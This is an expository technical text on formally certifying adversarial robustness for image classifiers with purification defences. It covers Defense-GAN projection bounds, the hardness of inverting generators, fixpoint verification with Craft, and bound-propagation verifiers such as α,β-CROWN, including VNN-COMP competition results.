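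A proof over generated inputs can still be useful for purification. If every input in the ball leads to a purified image $G(z)$ with $z$ in $Z$, the statement above is the classifier's half of a split proof, provided it holds for every code in $Z$. Fijalkow and Gupta define a weaker property called global robustness, which requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over a random code, all codes within $\epsilon$ of it give correctly labelled images. That is reasonable for codes that arise by chance, but an attacker can steer a purifier towards the exceptions.

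### Random purifiers and repeated attempts

For a diffusion purifier, which draws random numbers $r$ on each run, a guarantee has to limit the chance of a wrong label:

$$\Pr_r\big[f(P(x',r))\neq y\big]\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x'\in B_\epsilon(x)$$

This chance is separate from the small probability that a sampling-based certificate is wrong. The bound on it assumes the attacker chooses $x'$ before the purifier draws $r$. The bound can hold with a small $\delta$ even if every draw leaves some adversarial example in the ball, as long as different draws leave different ones. An attacker who knew the draw in advance could then succeed every time. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduces such an attacker to test diffusion purifiers.

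The bound also covers only one attempt. Over $N$ attempts with fresh random numbers, the attacker's chance of success is at most

$$1-(1-\delta)^N\le N\delta$$

With $\delta=0.001$, an attacker with 1,000 attempts could have a 63% chance of success. To keep the total risk below 1% over those attempts, the defender would have to prove a $\delta$ of about 0.00001. If attempts are unlimited, no fixed $\delta$ above zero is enough. The guarantee must therefore state how many attempts it covers. *DiffHammer* typically assumes ten, as with a login service that blocks the user after ten attempts, but Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters may keep no record of earlier attempts.

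Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, recommend fixing the random seed so that the same input always gives the same answer. As the attacker resubmitted each input, randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 became less accurate than its fixed-seed version, even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies. Fixing the seed made DiffPure less accurate against one standard attack, at 67% compared with 88% with fresh randomness, but cycling through three seeds restored accuracy to 88%. Stronger attacks have since made both absolute figures obsolete. An attacker who learns a fixed seed faces an ordinary deterministic pipeline, and the defender then needs the label guarantee for that seed.

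Voting over many draws helps the defender more. If $\delta$ is below one half for every input in the ball, the correct label wins an ideal vote over infinitely many draws, so that vote satisfies the label guarantee. A finite vote can come close. With $\delta=0.4$, the chance that 1,000 independent draws fail to give the correct label a majority is below one in 100 million.

The defender therefore also has to specify the rule for combining draws, which *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* calls the readout. On questions about text in photographs, one purifier lowered an AI agent's accuracy on clean images by 4.0 points when the readout was a vote over 20 draws, and by 10.8 points when it averaged the scores of four draws.

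### From test images to new ones

Each of these guarantees covers only the ball around one particular clean image. A certified accuracy of 40% on 100 test images means 40 proofs, each about one small ball, and a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that robustness in one set of neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in unseen ones. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), verifiers often use balls around test images because the balls that matter have no formal description.

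A certificate can't require robustness around every possible image, because any useful classifier has inputs on the boundary between two labels. In the two-line example, these are the points at height 0.5. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen instead look for the lowest confidence above which no allowed perturbation changes the label. Their guarantee covers new images, but it also has to cover meaningless static, since nobody can formally define a meaningful image. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs and estimate robustness over them statistically, so their result depends on how well the programs match real inputs.

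If the test images are a random sample of the images the system will receive, and 40 out of 100 are certified, then with 95% confidence between about 31% and 50% of all such images would be certified. This gives no guarantee for any particular new image, and it applies only to the network that the defender tested.

Retraining a network with a different random seed can greatly change the share of images that can be certified. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Their accuracies were almost identical, but at one small radius the share of images certified averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The networks that did best on one half of the test images also did best on the other half, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For classifiers that detect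 frost in pictures of Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%. Chance may explain much of that low figure, since there were ten networks and 50 images in each half, but it is still a reason not to pick a network by its certified score on a small test set.

A defender can also run the verifier on each input as it arrives. The verifier then has the possibly attacked image $x'$, not the clean image $x$. Suppose it proves that the label is constant within $\epsilon$ of $x'$. If the attacker moved the image by at most $\epsilon$, then $x$ lies within that ball, so the attack did not change the label. The label may still be wrong, because the pipeline may misclassify the clean image. Verification time is also an obstacle. Le and Cao allowed their verifier up to five minutes per image, for four-layer networks and images of 28 by 28 pixels.

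## Guarantees for defences that search for the nearest generated image

Defense-GAN purifies an image by searching for a latent code, so a proof about its output has to cover the search. For an input $x'$, the search repeats the same update $L$ times from each of $R$ random starting codes, with a small step size $\alpha$:

$$z_{i+1}=z_i-\alpha\,\nabla_z\|G(z_i)-x'\|_2^2$$

The defence searches from several starting codes and keeps the best code it finds, because a single search can get stuck in a local minimum, a code from which every small move makes the match worse. With $L=100$ on MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues found that using 20 starting codes instead of one raised accuracy from 53% to 95% under a simple attack made on a substitute network. The searches don't interact, so a graphics card can run them in parallel. In the researchers' timings, the longest search took 0.54 seconds from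 one starting code and 0.83 seconds from 20.

### How far the purified image can be from the clean one

A bound on the purified image needs three quantities, all measured as $\ell_2$ distances:

- $\eta$ is the distance from the clean image $x$ to the closest image in the generator's range.
- $\epsilon$ is the attack size, the furthest the attacker can move $x$.
- $\tau$ is the search's shortfall. If the closest generated image to $x'$ is at distance $d$, the search returns one at distance $d+\tau$ or less.

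Let $G(z_x)$ be the generated image closest to the clean image, at distance $\eta$. The attacker moves the input by at most $\epsilon$, so $G(z_x)$ is within $\eta+\epsilon$ of $x'$. The closest generated image to $x'$ can't be further away than that, and the search does at most $\tau$ worse:

$$\|P(x')-x'\|_2\le\eta+\epsilon+\tau$$

Going from $x'$ back to the clean image adds at most another $\epsilon$:

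$$\|P(x')-x\|_2\le\eta+2\epsilon+\tau$$

With $\eta=1.0$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\tau=0.2$, the purified image lies within 2.2 of the clean one, while the attacked image lies within 0.5. A defender who relied on distance alone would therefore be worse off with the purifier, because the classifier would need a certificate at radius 2.2 instead of 0.5.

Projection can help only because the classifier no longer has to be correct on every image within that distance. It has to be correct on the generated ones, which form the intermediate set for the proof:

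$$S=\{G(z):\|G(z)-x\|_2\le\eta+2\epsilon+\tau\}$$

Suppose the closest generated image that the classifier gets wrong is at distance $D$ from $x$. The label is then safe whenever

$$\epsilon<\frac{D-\eta-\tau}{2}$$

In the example with two lines in the plane, $\eta$ and $\tau$ are zero and the other line is at distance 1, so the formula gives 0.5. With the stray sliver at distance 0.2, it gives 0.1. Both values match the distances calculated directly, so the factor of two cannot be removed in general.

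The bound is much weaker against an attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit. Samangouei and colleagues tested attacks that could change every pixel of a digit by 0.3. A digit has 784 pixels, so such an attack can move the image an $\ell_2$ distance of $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$. Even with a perfect generator and a perfect search, the purified image could be 16.8 from the clean one, and no two images of this size are more than 28 apart. A set $S$ that large would almost certainly include other digits.

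A defender can bound $\eta$ by running the search on the clean image, because any generated image it finds gives an upper limit. Bounding $\tau$ is much harder, because the defender has to prove, for every input in the ball, that no other code gives a much smaller distance than the one the search found. Extra restarts make a small $\tau$ more plausible but don't prove it.

A longer search lowers $\tau$ and so improves the guarantee, but Defense-GAN's measured accuracy under attack fell when its search ran longer, and Athalye and colleagues reported 0% accuracy with perfect projection. Some of its measured robustness came from the search failing to find the nearest generated image, and such failures can only weaken a worst-case bound.

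### Checking the distance after the search

A defender can avoid $\tau$ altogether by measuring how far the purified image ended up from the input. Call this leftover distance $r=\|P(x')-x'\|_2$. The clean image is within $\epsilon$ of the input, so

$$\|P(x')-x\|_2\le r+\epsilon$$

This holds however badly the search went. If $r=1.2$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the purified image is within 1.7 of the clean one, even if a much better code existed. A defence that rejects every input with $r$ above a threshold $\theta$ guarantees that every accepted output lies within $\theta+\epsilon$ of the clean image. A poor search makes the defence reject more inputs without producing false certificates.

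Samangouei and colleagues proposed almost the same test, using the squared distance, to detect attacks. It worked best with many search steps and restarts, but it detected small perturbations poorly when the false-alarm rate was kept low. Moving an image by $\epsilon$ changes its distance to the range by at most $\epsilon$, so the change from a small attack can be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in this distance among clean images. An adversarial image that lies in the generator's range has a best distance of zero, and Jalal and colleagues reduced a projection defence with a rejection rule to 0% accuracy. The guarantee therefore still needs a proof that the classifier is correct on all generated images within $\theta+\epsilon$ of the clean one.

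The measured version is weaker because it guarantees only that each input in the ball gets either the right label or a rejection. In the worked example, the search finds a generated image within $\eta+\tau=1.2$ of the clean image, so a threshold of 1.2 is enough to accept the clean image. An attacker could increase this distance to as much as 1.7 and force a rejection. Raising the threshold to 1.7 would prevent that, but the bound would go back to 2.2. Rejections may be acceptable when a person can check the rejected images, but they are much less acceptable in a car that has to react to a traffic light.

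When a new image $x'$ arrives, the defender does not have the clean image $x$ and cannot draw a set around it, but a similar argument works. If the defence would have accepted $x$, the purified version of $x$ lies within $\theta$ of $x$, and therefore within $\theta+\epsilon$ of $x'$. If the classifier gives the same label to every generated image within $\theta+\epsilon$ of $x'$, the attack cannot have changed the label. To check this, the defender would have to run a verifier over a region of latent codes for every input, which takes far longer than the search.

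### When gradient descent finds the right code

Several groups have proved that the search succeeds for generators with particular kinds of weights. Most proofs concern ReLU networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and replaces negative results with zero. Here, $k$ is the number of entries in the latent code and $n$ is the number in the image.

Hand and Voroninski (2018), in *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk*, studied generators with independent Gaussian random weights and no bias terms (constants added in each layer), where each layer is larger than the one before by at least a logarithmic factor. The target is an image that the generator made from some code $z_0$, with no noise added. They proved that, with high probability over the weights, gradient descent can make progress from every code except zero, which is a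 local maximum, and codes near $z_0$ or near a negative multiple of it. They did not prove that any specific algorithm reaches $z_0$.

In *Rate-Optimal Denoising with Deep Neural Networks*, Heckel, Huang and colleagues (2019) gave a gradient descent algorithm that escapes the bad region near the negative multiple. Before each step, it compares the current code $z$ with $-z$ and keeps whichever gives the image closer to the target. Under similar assumptions about the weights, they proved that the algorithm ends up close to the right code, even when the target contains a moderate amount of random noise.

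Heckel and colleagues' limit on the number of steps grows with the 86th power of the number of layers. For three layers, that is about $10^{41}$ times an unspecified constant. They call their constants highly conservative and found that the method worked far more widely in experiments, but the theorem can't certify a defence that runs for only 200 steps.

*Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (Cocola, 2022) removed the requirement that every layer be larger than the last, which excludes many real generators. Each layer only has to be larger than the latent code by a sufficient factor, which depends on the depth and on logarithmic terms, so a layer may be smaller than the one before it. The result still assumes Gaussian weights.

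### Inverting the generator one layer at a time

Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, worked backwards from the image instead of using gradient descent. Consider one layer with output $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz)$. Each positive output gives a linear equation for $z$, because the ReLU left it unchanged, while each zero output gives only an inequality. With Gaussian weights, about half the outputs are positive, so a layer with at least 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs very probably gives enough equations to determine $z$ uniquely. Repeating the calculation for each earlier layer recovers the latent code in polynomial time.

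Lei and colleagues also allowed for errors in the image, with a limit on their size but no assumption about their direction. If no pixel is off by more than $\epsilon$, each layer has at least five times as many outputs as inputs, and the error is small enough to begin with, the recovered code is off by at most

$$\left(\frac{2}{c}\right)^{d}\epsilon$$

in any entry. Here $d$ is the number of layers and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 2 that depends on the weights. If $c$ were 0.5, four layers would multiply the error by up to 256. A defender would then need a further bound on how much the generator stretches that error when it turns the code back into an image.

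*When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?*, by Aberdam, Simon and Elad (2020), comes closest to what a defender needs, because its conditions apply to trained weights. The conditions concern how many units in each hidden layer are active, meaning nonzero. For typical weight matrices, only one code with a given pattern of activity can have produced the image if the number of active units at least doubles from one layer to the next and the number in the last hidden layer is less than about half the number of pixels.

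Finding that code reliably from an inexact image requires much stricter conditions. Each hidden unit contributes to the next layer through one column of the weight matrix, and the columns of different units must point in sufficiently different directions. The number of active units must be below $1/(3\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the largest cosine between two columns, allowing for the next layer's inactive units. If $\mu$ is 0.1, at most three units in the layer can be active.

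The error limit also compounds from layer to layer. For columns of length 1 and three active units, each hidden layer multiplies the limit by about 7.3, so two hidden layers multiply it by more than 50. These conditions depend on which units are active for a given image, so a defender would have to establish them separately for each image.

### What trained generators and attackers change

The first layer of Samangouei and colleagues' generator for digits produces 4,096 numbers and the last produces an image of 784 pixels, so the layers do not keep growing. Cocola's theorem could allow for the shrinking, but it does not cover the generator's convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position, or its last layer, which ends in a sigmoid function instead of a ReLU.

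A more basic difficulty is that the weights come from training rather than being drawn at random. Heckel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the Gaussian assumption partly because the weights of trained networks often have statistics that look Gaussian. This is weak support, because the proofs also need the weights within each layer to be independent, and training has to make them depend on one another for the output to look like a digit. Heckel and colleagues did find in experiments that generators trained on real images reduced noise at the rate they had predicted. The theory may therefore describe typical behaviour well, but an attacker looks for exceptions to it.

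The theorems on random noise are also easy to misread as robustness results. Heckel and colleagues proved that the search reduces the squared length of Gaussian noise to a fraction of order $k/n$. In the simplest case, where the range is a flat $k$-dimensional surface, projection keeps only the part of the noise that lies along the surface. Random noise spreads evenly over all $n$ directions, so on average a fraction $k/n$ of its squared length remains.

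Take a code of 100 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072. Random noise of length 0.5 shrinks to about

$$0.5\times\sqrt{100/3072}\approx0.09$$

An attacker with the same budget can put the whole perturbation along the surface, and projection leaves all 0.5 of it in place. The theorem is correct in both cases because its bound holds with high probability over random noise, and it does not cover the few directions an attacker would choose.

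Heckel and colleagues also have a result on noise for autoencoders, which assumes a limit on how much the network amplifies its input but doesn't require random weights. It also applies only to random noise, and it requires a very short code. For images of 3,072 numbers and a decoder with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, their condition allows a code of at most six numbers.

Cocola's work includes a bound that covers errors in any direction. For small enough errors, the distance from the recovered image to the true generated one is at most a constant times the size of the error. This is the right form for an adversarial guarantee, but the permitted errors are extremely small. Their maximum size shrinks with the 42nd power of the depth, so for three layers it is less than $10^{-20}$ times the length of the latent code, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

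A bound of this kind also has to absorb the generator's own imperfection. Clean photographs do not lie exactly in the range, so the difference between $x'$ and the generated image $G(z_x)$ can be as large as $\eta+\epsilon$. If a theorem places the purified image within $C(\eta+\epsilon)$ of $G(z_x)$, then

$$\|P(x')-x\|_2\le\eta+C(\eta+\epsilon)$$

The constant $C$ can't be below 1 when errors may point along the range, because an exact projection leaves such errors unchanged. With $C=1$, the worked example gives 2.5, which is slightly worse than the 2.2 from the direct argument but would not require assuming a value for $\tau$.

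Shah, Hyder and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Convergent Algorithms for Solving Inverse Problems Using Generative Models*, by contrast, assume a procedure that finds a nearly closest generated image. They use this assumption to prove convergence when reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. In their experiments the procedure is ordinary gradient descent, which they found to work very well. A guarantee for a projection defence would need to prove that the procedure finds such an image.

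Shah and colleagues also handle images outside the generator's range by adding a correction with few nonzero entries to the generated image. This is sensible for reconstruction, but it could be harmful in a defence, since the correction might restore an attacker's changes to a few pixels.

### Why no theorem covers every generator

Lei and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a four-layer ReLU generator can produce a given image exactly is NP-complete. So no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof encodes a logic puzzle called 3-SAT in the generator. Solving the puzzle means setting variables to true or false so that many short conditions all hold.

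*On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Duman Keles and Hegde, 2023) gives a construction of this type. Each entry of the latent code represents a variable, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Each condition has a hidden unit that outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds, and the last layer adds up these outputs. The generator can output 0 only if some setting of the variables satisfies every condition, so a method that could always find a code producing 0 when one exists could also find such a setting. Extra layers handle entries that are not exactly 1 or −1.

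Defense-GAN needs only an approximate match, but Duman Keles and Hegde proved that, for $\ell_2$ distance, finding even an approximate match can take time exponential in the length of the code. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI model refuted that conjecture in October 2026, and *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reported the result a day after its release. The exponential lower bounds are therefore no longer supported, including the sharper ones that Duman Keles and Hegde based on a stronger version of the hypothesis.

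The claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) changes little for a defender. The proof that exact inversion is NP-complete does not use ETH. The constructions for approximate matching start from two NP-complete graph problems, so a fast general method would still imply that P equals NP. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

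Hardness results of this kind concern the worst generator that someone could construct. A particular trained generator may be easy to search, and these results don't rule out a proof for it, but the proof would have to use facts about its weights.

### Verifying the loop itself

A verifier can try to follow the search's actual steps instead of proving that it finds the best code. The most direct way is to unroll the loop by writing out all $L$ updates as one long network. Samangouei and colleagues described this unrolled calculation to explain why gradient attacks on Defense-GAN require so much computation, and a verifier would have to analyse a network of the same length.

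The generator has four layers with weights. Each update passes forwards through them to generate an image and backwards to calculate the gradient, so it counts as about eight layers. With $L=200$ updates from each of $R=10$ starting codes, the verifier has to analyse ten chains of about 1,600 layers each, and then the comparison that picks the best result. The starting codes also have to be fixed, or the proof must cover every possible draw.

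Long chains are a problem because a verifier's approximations build up from layer to layer. If each update made the set of possible values just 5% wider, the set would be about 17,000 times wider after 200 updates. The backward pass makes this worse because a ReLU unit passes the gradient on only when it is active, so the gradient can jump when the unit switches. The final choice among ten codes can also jump from one generated image to a completely different one.

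A loop that settles on a single answer permits a much shorter proof. Take the update $z\leftarrow0.5z+x$, where $x$ may be anything between 0.9 and 1.1. Guess that $z$ lies between 1.5 and 2.5. One update takes that interval to

$$[0.5\times1.5+0.9,\;0.5\times2.5+1.1]=[1.65,\,2.35]$$

The new interval lies inside the old one, so further updates cannot leave it, and the final value must also be in it. The true final values, $2x$, run from 1.8 to 2.2. More updates tighten the interval towards this range, and the verifier does not need the number of steps the real loop takes.

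*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea to neural networks in a tool called Craft. Standard program analysis keeps a set that covers every intermediate state of a loop, and this set is often too large to prove anything about the result. Craft keeps only the latest set and checks whether one more update maps it into itself. It combines slanted and upright boxes to form these sets because they are fairly tight and checking them takes little compute. On one network, the full method certified 30 of 100 images, while Craft with only upright boxes certified none.

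Müller and colleagues tested Craft on monDEQs, classifiers whose hidden state is the solution of an equation and whose design guarantees exactly one solution. The table gives results for the first 100 test images in each collection. "Survived attack" is the number of images that a strong attack failed to break, so at most that many are robust.

| Network | Numbers in hidden state | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Correct | Survived attack | Certified | Seconds per image |
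|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 0.05 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 2/255 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 |

On the largest network, Craft certified 29 of the 32 images that could have been robust. The previous best method could not handle more than 87 hidden numbers. On the smallest network in the table, it certified 18 images, while Craft certified 36. The CIFAR-10 radius is a quarter of the usual 8/255.

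Defense-GAN's search does not meet Craft's conditions. Craft requires a loop that is guaranteed to converge to one solution for each input, but Defense-GAN uses restarts because its search can converge to many different points. The search also stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not it has converged. Craft's certificate applies to the exact solution, so even if the search were guaranteed to converge to one solution, the certificate would not cover the error from stopping early.

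A designer could build a purifier that meets the conditions. One option is to use a smooth generator and add a penalty on large codes, $\lambda\|z\|_2^2$, to the squared distance. Within a bounded region of codes, a large enough $\lambda$ leaves only one minimum. The penalty also pulls every code towards zero, so different inputs would produce increasingly similar images, and the purifier might lose detail that the classifier needs. Another option is to train a monDEQ to clean images. Müller and colleagues certified only classifiers and a flight-control network, so how well a monDEQ purifier would work is an open question. For the existing Defense-GAN, measuring the leftover distance avoids the 1,600-layer proof and leaves only the classifier to verify on the generated images nearby.

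## Verifying a one-pass purifier and its classifier as one network

A purifier that makes a single pass through a network, with no search loop, can be verified together with its classifier. The purified image goes straight into the classifier, so the two form one deeper network with fixed weights, which a defender can give to an existing verifier like any other network. This works for MagNet's autoencoder, and for a variational autoencoder if the defender always decodes the mean of the encoder's distribution instead of a random sample from it.

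### An attack as a set of constraints

To prove the label guarantee, a verifier shows that no successful attack exists. Duong and colleagues describe the usual encoding, which lists what a successful attack would have to satisfy:

- Every input value stays inside the ball. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, a colour value of 0.5 can become anything from about 0.469 to 0.531, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such ranges.
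- Every unit in both networks computes its value correctly. In a ReLU network, unit $j$ of layer $i$ has the value $v_{i,j}=\max\big(0,\sum_k w_{i,j,k}\,v_{i-1,k}+b_{i,j}\big)$. The purifier's outputs are the classifier's inputs.
- Some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. With ten labels, this can happen in nine ways.

If no set of values satisfies all of these constraints, the label guarantee holds. Any set that does satisfy them includes an adversarial image, which the defender can confirm by running the pipeline on it.

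Most verifiers express the last constraint as a margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of a wrong one. The guarantee holds if every margin stays above zero over the whole ball. Finding the smallest margin exactly is usually too slow, so the verifier calculates a lower bound on it. A positive bound completes the proof, while a negative one means either that an adversarial image exists or that the bound is too loose.

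### Intervals and the clamp

Interval propagation is the simplest way to bound the margin. The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on each unit's value, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a-3b$, its lower bound is twice the lower bound of $a$ minus three times the upper bound of $b$. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

*Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a network that reads road signs. Its score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3, and its score for "yield" between 2 and 4. Because these ranges overlap, the verifier can't determine which sign the network will report, even if the true scores never cross.

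A purifier with a single input shows how such looseness arises. It limits its input to at most 1:

$$P(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$$

Suppose the attacker can choose any $x$ from 0.8 to 1.4 and the classifier gives the right label whenever $P(x)$ is above 0.5. The true outputs run from 0.8 to 1, so the pipeline is safe. Interval propagation puts $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ between 0.8 and 1.4 and $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ between 0 and 0.4, so their difference lies between

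$$0.8-0.4=0.4\quad\text{and}\quad1.4-0=1.4$$

The proof fails because 0.4 is below 0.5. The calculation gets 0.4 by pairing the smallest value of $\mathrm{relu}(x)$, which occurs at $x=0.8$, with the largest value of $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, at $x=1.4$, even though no single input produces both.

Purifiers are especially prone to this problem because many denoising networks estimate the noise in an image and subtract it, and the estimate rises and falls with the input. If a clean value $c$ has a perturbation $d$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, a perfect purifier estimates $d$ exactly and always outputs $c+d-d=c$. Interval propagation treats the input and the estimate as independent, so it puts the output anywhere within $2\epsilon$ of $c$, and the perfect purifier appears to double the perturbation. Ten such stages would appear to multiply it by 1,024.

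The looseness also depends on how the designer writes the function. For inputs of 0 or more, which include all pixel values, the clamp is the same function as

$$P(x)=1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x)$$

Here $1-x$ runs from −0.4 to 0.2, the ReLU turns this into 0 to 0.2, so the output runs from 0.8 to 1. The intervals are now exact because $x$ appears only once.

### Linear bounds

Linear bounds avoid much of the problem by limiting each unit with formulas in the input instead of with fixed numbers. In the original clamp, $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is simply $x$ over the whole range. The other term is flat until $x=1$ and then rises to 0.4, so it never goes above the straight line that joins its two ends:

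$$\mathrm{relu}(x-1)\le\tfrac{2}{3}(x-0.8)$$

Subtracting this line from $x$ gives a lower bound on the purifier's output:

$$P(x)\ge x-\tfrac{2}{3}(x-0.8)=\tfrac{1}{3}x+\tfrac{8}{15}$$

The smallest value of the right-hand side is 0.8, at $x=0.8$. That is the true minimum, so the proof succeeds.

For an upper bound, the verifier needs a line below $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, and $\alpha(x-1)$ works for any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 1.4 on $P(x)$, while a slope of 1 gives a bound of 1, which is again exact. Choosing good slopes also matters in large networks, and the verifier α,β-CROWN optimizes them by gradient ascent.

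To bound a whole pipeline, the verifier starts from the margin and works backwards. At each ReLU it substitutes a line above or below, whichever keeps the bound valid, until only the input values remain. The margin is then at least $a\cdot x'+b$ for some list of coefficients $a$ and some number $b$. Over an $\ell_\infty$ ball around the clean image $x$, the smallest value of this formula is

$$a\cdot x+b-\epsilon\|a\|_1$$

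where $\|a\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the coefficients. For an $\ell_2$ ball, the Euclidean length $\|a\|_2$ replaces it.

These bounds lose accuracy only at unstable units, whose input can be positive or negative within the ball. If a unit's input runs from −0.3 to 0.3, the line above the ReLU is up to 0.15 too high. A thousand such units, each affecting the margin with a weight of 0.01, could loosen the bound by up to 1.5. Linear bounds are exact for a single clamp, but they can still be too loose to be useful for a purifier with thousands of unstable units.

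### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, a method known as branch and bound. Splitting the clamp at $x=1$ rescues the interval proof:

| Input range | $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ | $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ | Interval bounds on $P(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 | 0.8 to 1 |
| 1 to 1.4 | 1 to 1.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

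Both lower bounds are above 0.5, so the pipeline is safe for every input. The bounds on the upper part are still loose, since the true output there is always 1, but they are tight enough for the proof.

A verifier can split either the inputs or the ReLU units. Both give the same result for the clamp, because $\mathrm{relu}(x-1)$ switches on at exactly $x=1$. But for images, halving the range of each of 3,072 colour values would create $2^{3072}$ cases, so verifiers usually split unstable units instead. In one case the unit is off and outputs zero, and in the other it is on and passes its input through unchanged, so neither case needs an approximation for that unit.

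VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, shows how much the choice matters. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for SuperSimple, a baseline that uses linear bounds without splitting, and Agate, which uses intervals and splits the inputs. On the drone collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, SuperSimple proved 54 properties and Agate 85, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139 that were true. On a set of small image classifiers with 784 or 3,072 inputs, SuperSimple proved 21 properties, Agate none and α,β-CROWN 25. Agate was unfinished, so its results understate what intervals can do, but one would expect SuperSimple to overtake it as the number of inputs grows.

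Each unstable unit can double the number of cases a verifier has to consider. With 20 unstable units there may be about a million cases, and if a purifier adds 20 more, there may be about a trillion. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds one adversarial image, but to certify a ball it has to prove every case. Most cases need no further splitting, because settling a few important units often tightens the bound enough.

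Researchers are also getting better at discarding parts of the problem early. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses linear constraints to remove regions that cannot contain an attack, which reduced the number of cases by 96% in some instances. In the worst case, fewer than five extra unstable units would cancel out this 25-fold reduction.

### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete, so no verifier can solve every case quickly unless P equals NP. One of the competition's benchmarks uses the construction from the proof to turn 3-SAT instances into networks with one hidden layer.

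As in the construction for inverting generators, each input stands for a variable and each condition has its own unit, but here 0 stands for false instead of −1. For the condition "$a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $c$ is true", the unit

$$\mathrm{relu}(b-a-c)$$

outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. If every such unit outputs 0, the inputs solve the puzzle, provided that each input is exactly 0 or 1. Without that proviso, setting every input to 0.5 would satisfy every condition. The network therefore needs a second output to rule out intermediate values. One suitable expression is

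$$\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(2x-1)$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends. Like the clamp, it is a difference between two related quantities, so interval bounds work poorly on it.

Proving that no input passes both tests means proving that the constraint problem has no solution. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that current solvers can take time exponential in the number of neurons.

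The worst case is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. The benchmark contains 100 random puzzles, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables each, and four verifiers answered all 100 correctly. A purifier will not normally contain a hard logic puzzle, but a defender can't assume that verification will be fast just because it was fast for another network of the same size.

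### What the best verifiers can prove

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It had also won the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months using an AI coding assistant, came a close second in 2026, settling 3,108 queries. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools combine linear bounds, computed on graphics cards, with branch and bound.

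The table shows results for α,β-CROWN on networks of very different sizes. "Inputs" is the number of values that can vary.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
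| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count evidently does not determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query on the largest network, partly because some of those queries let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their queries undecided.

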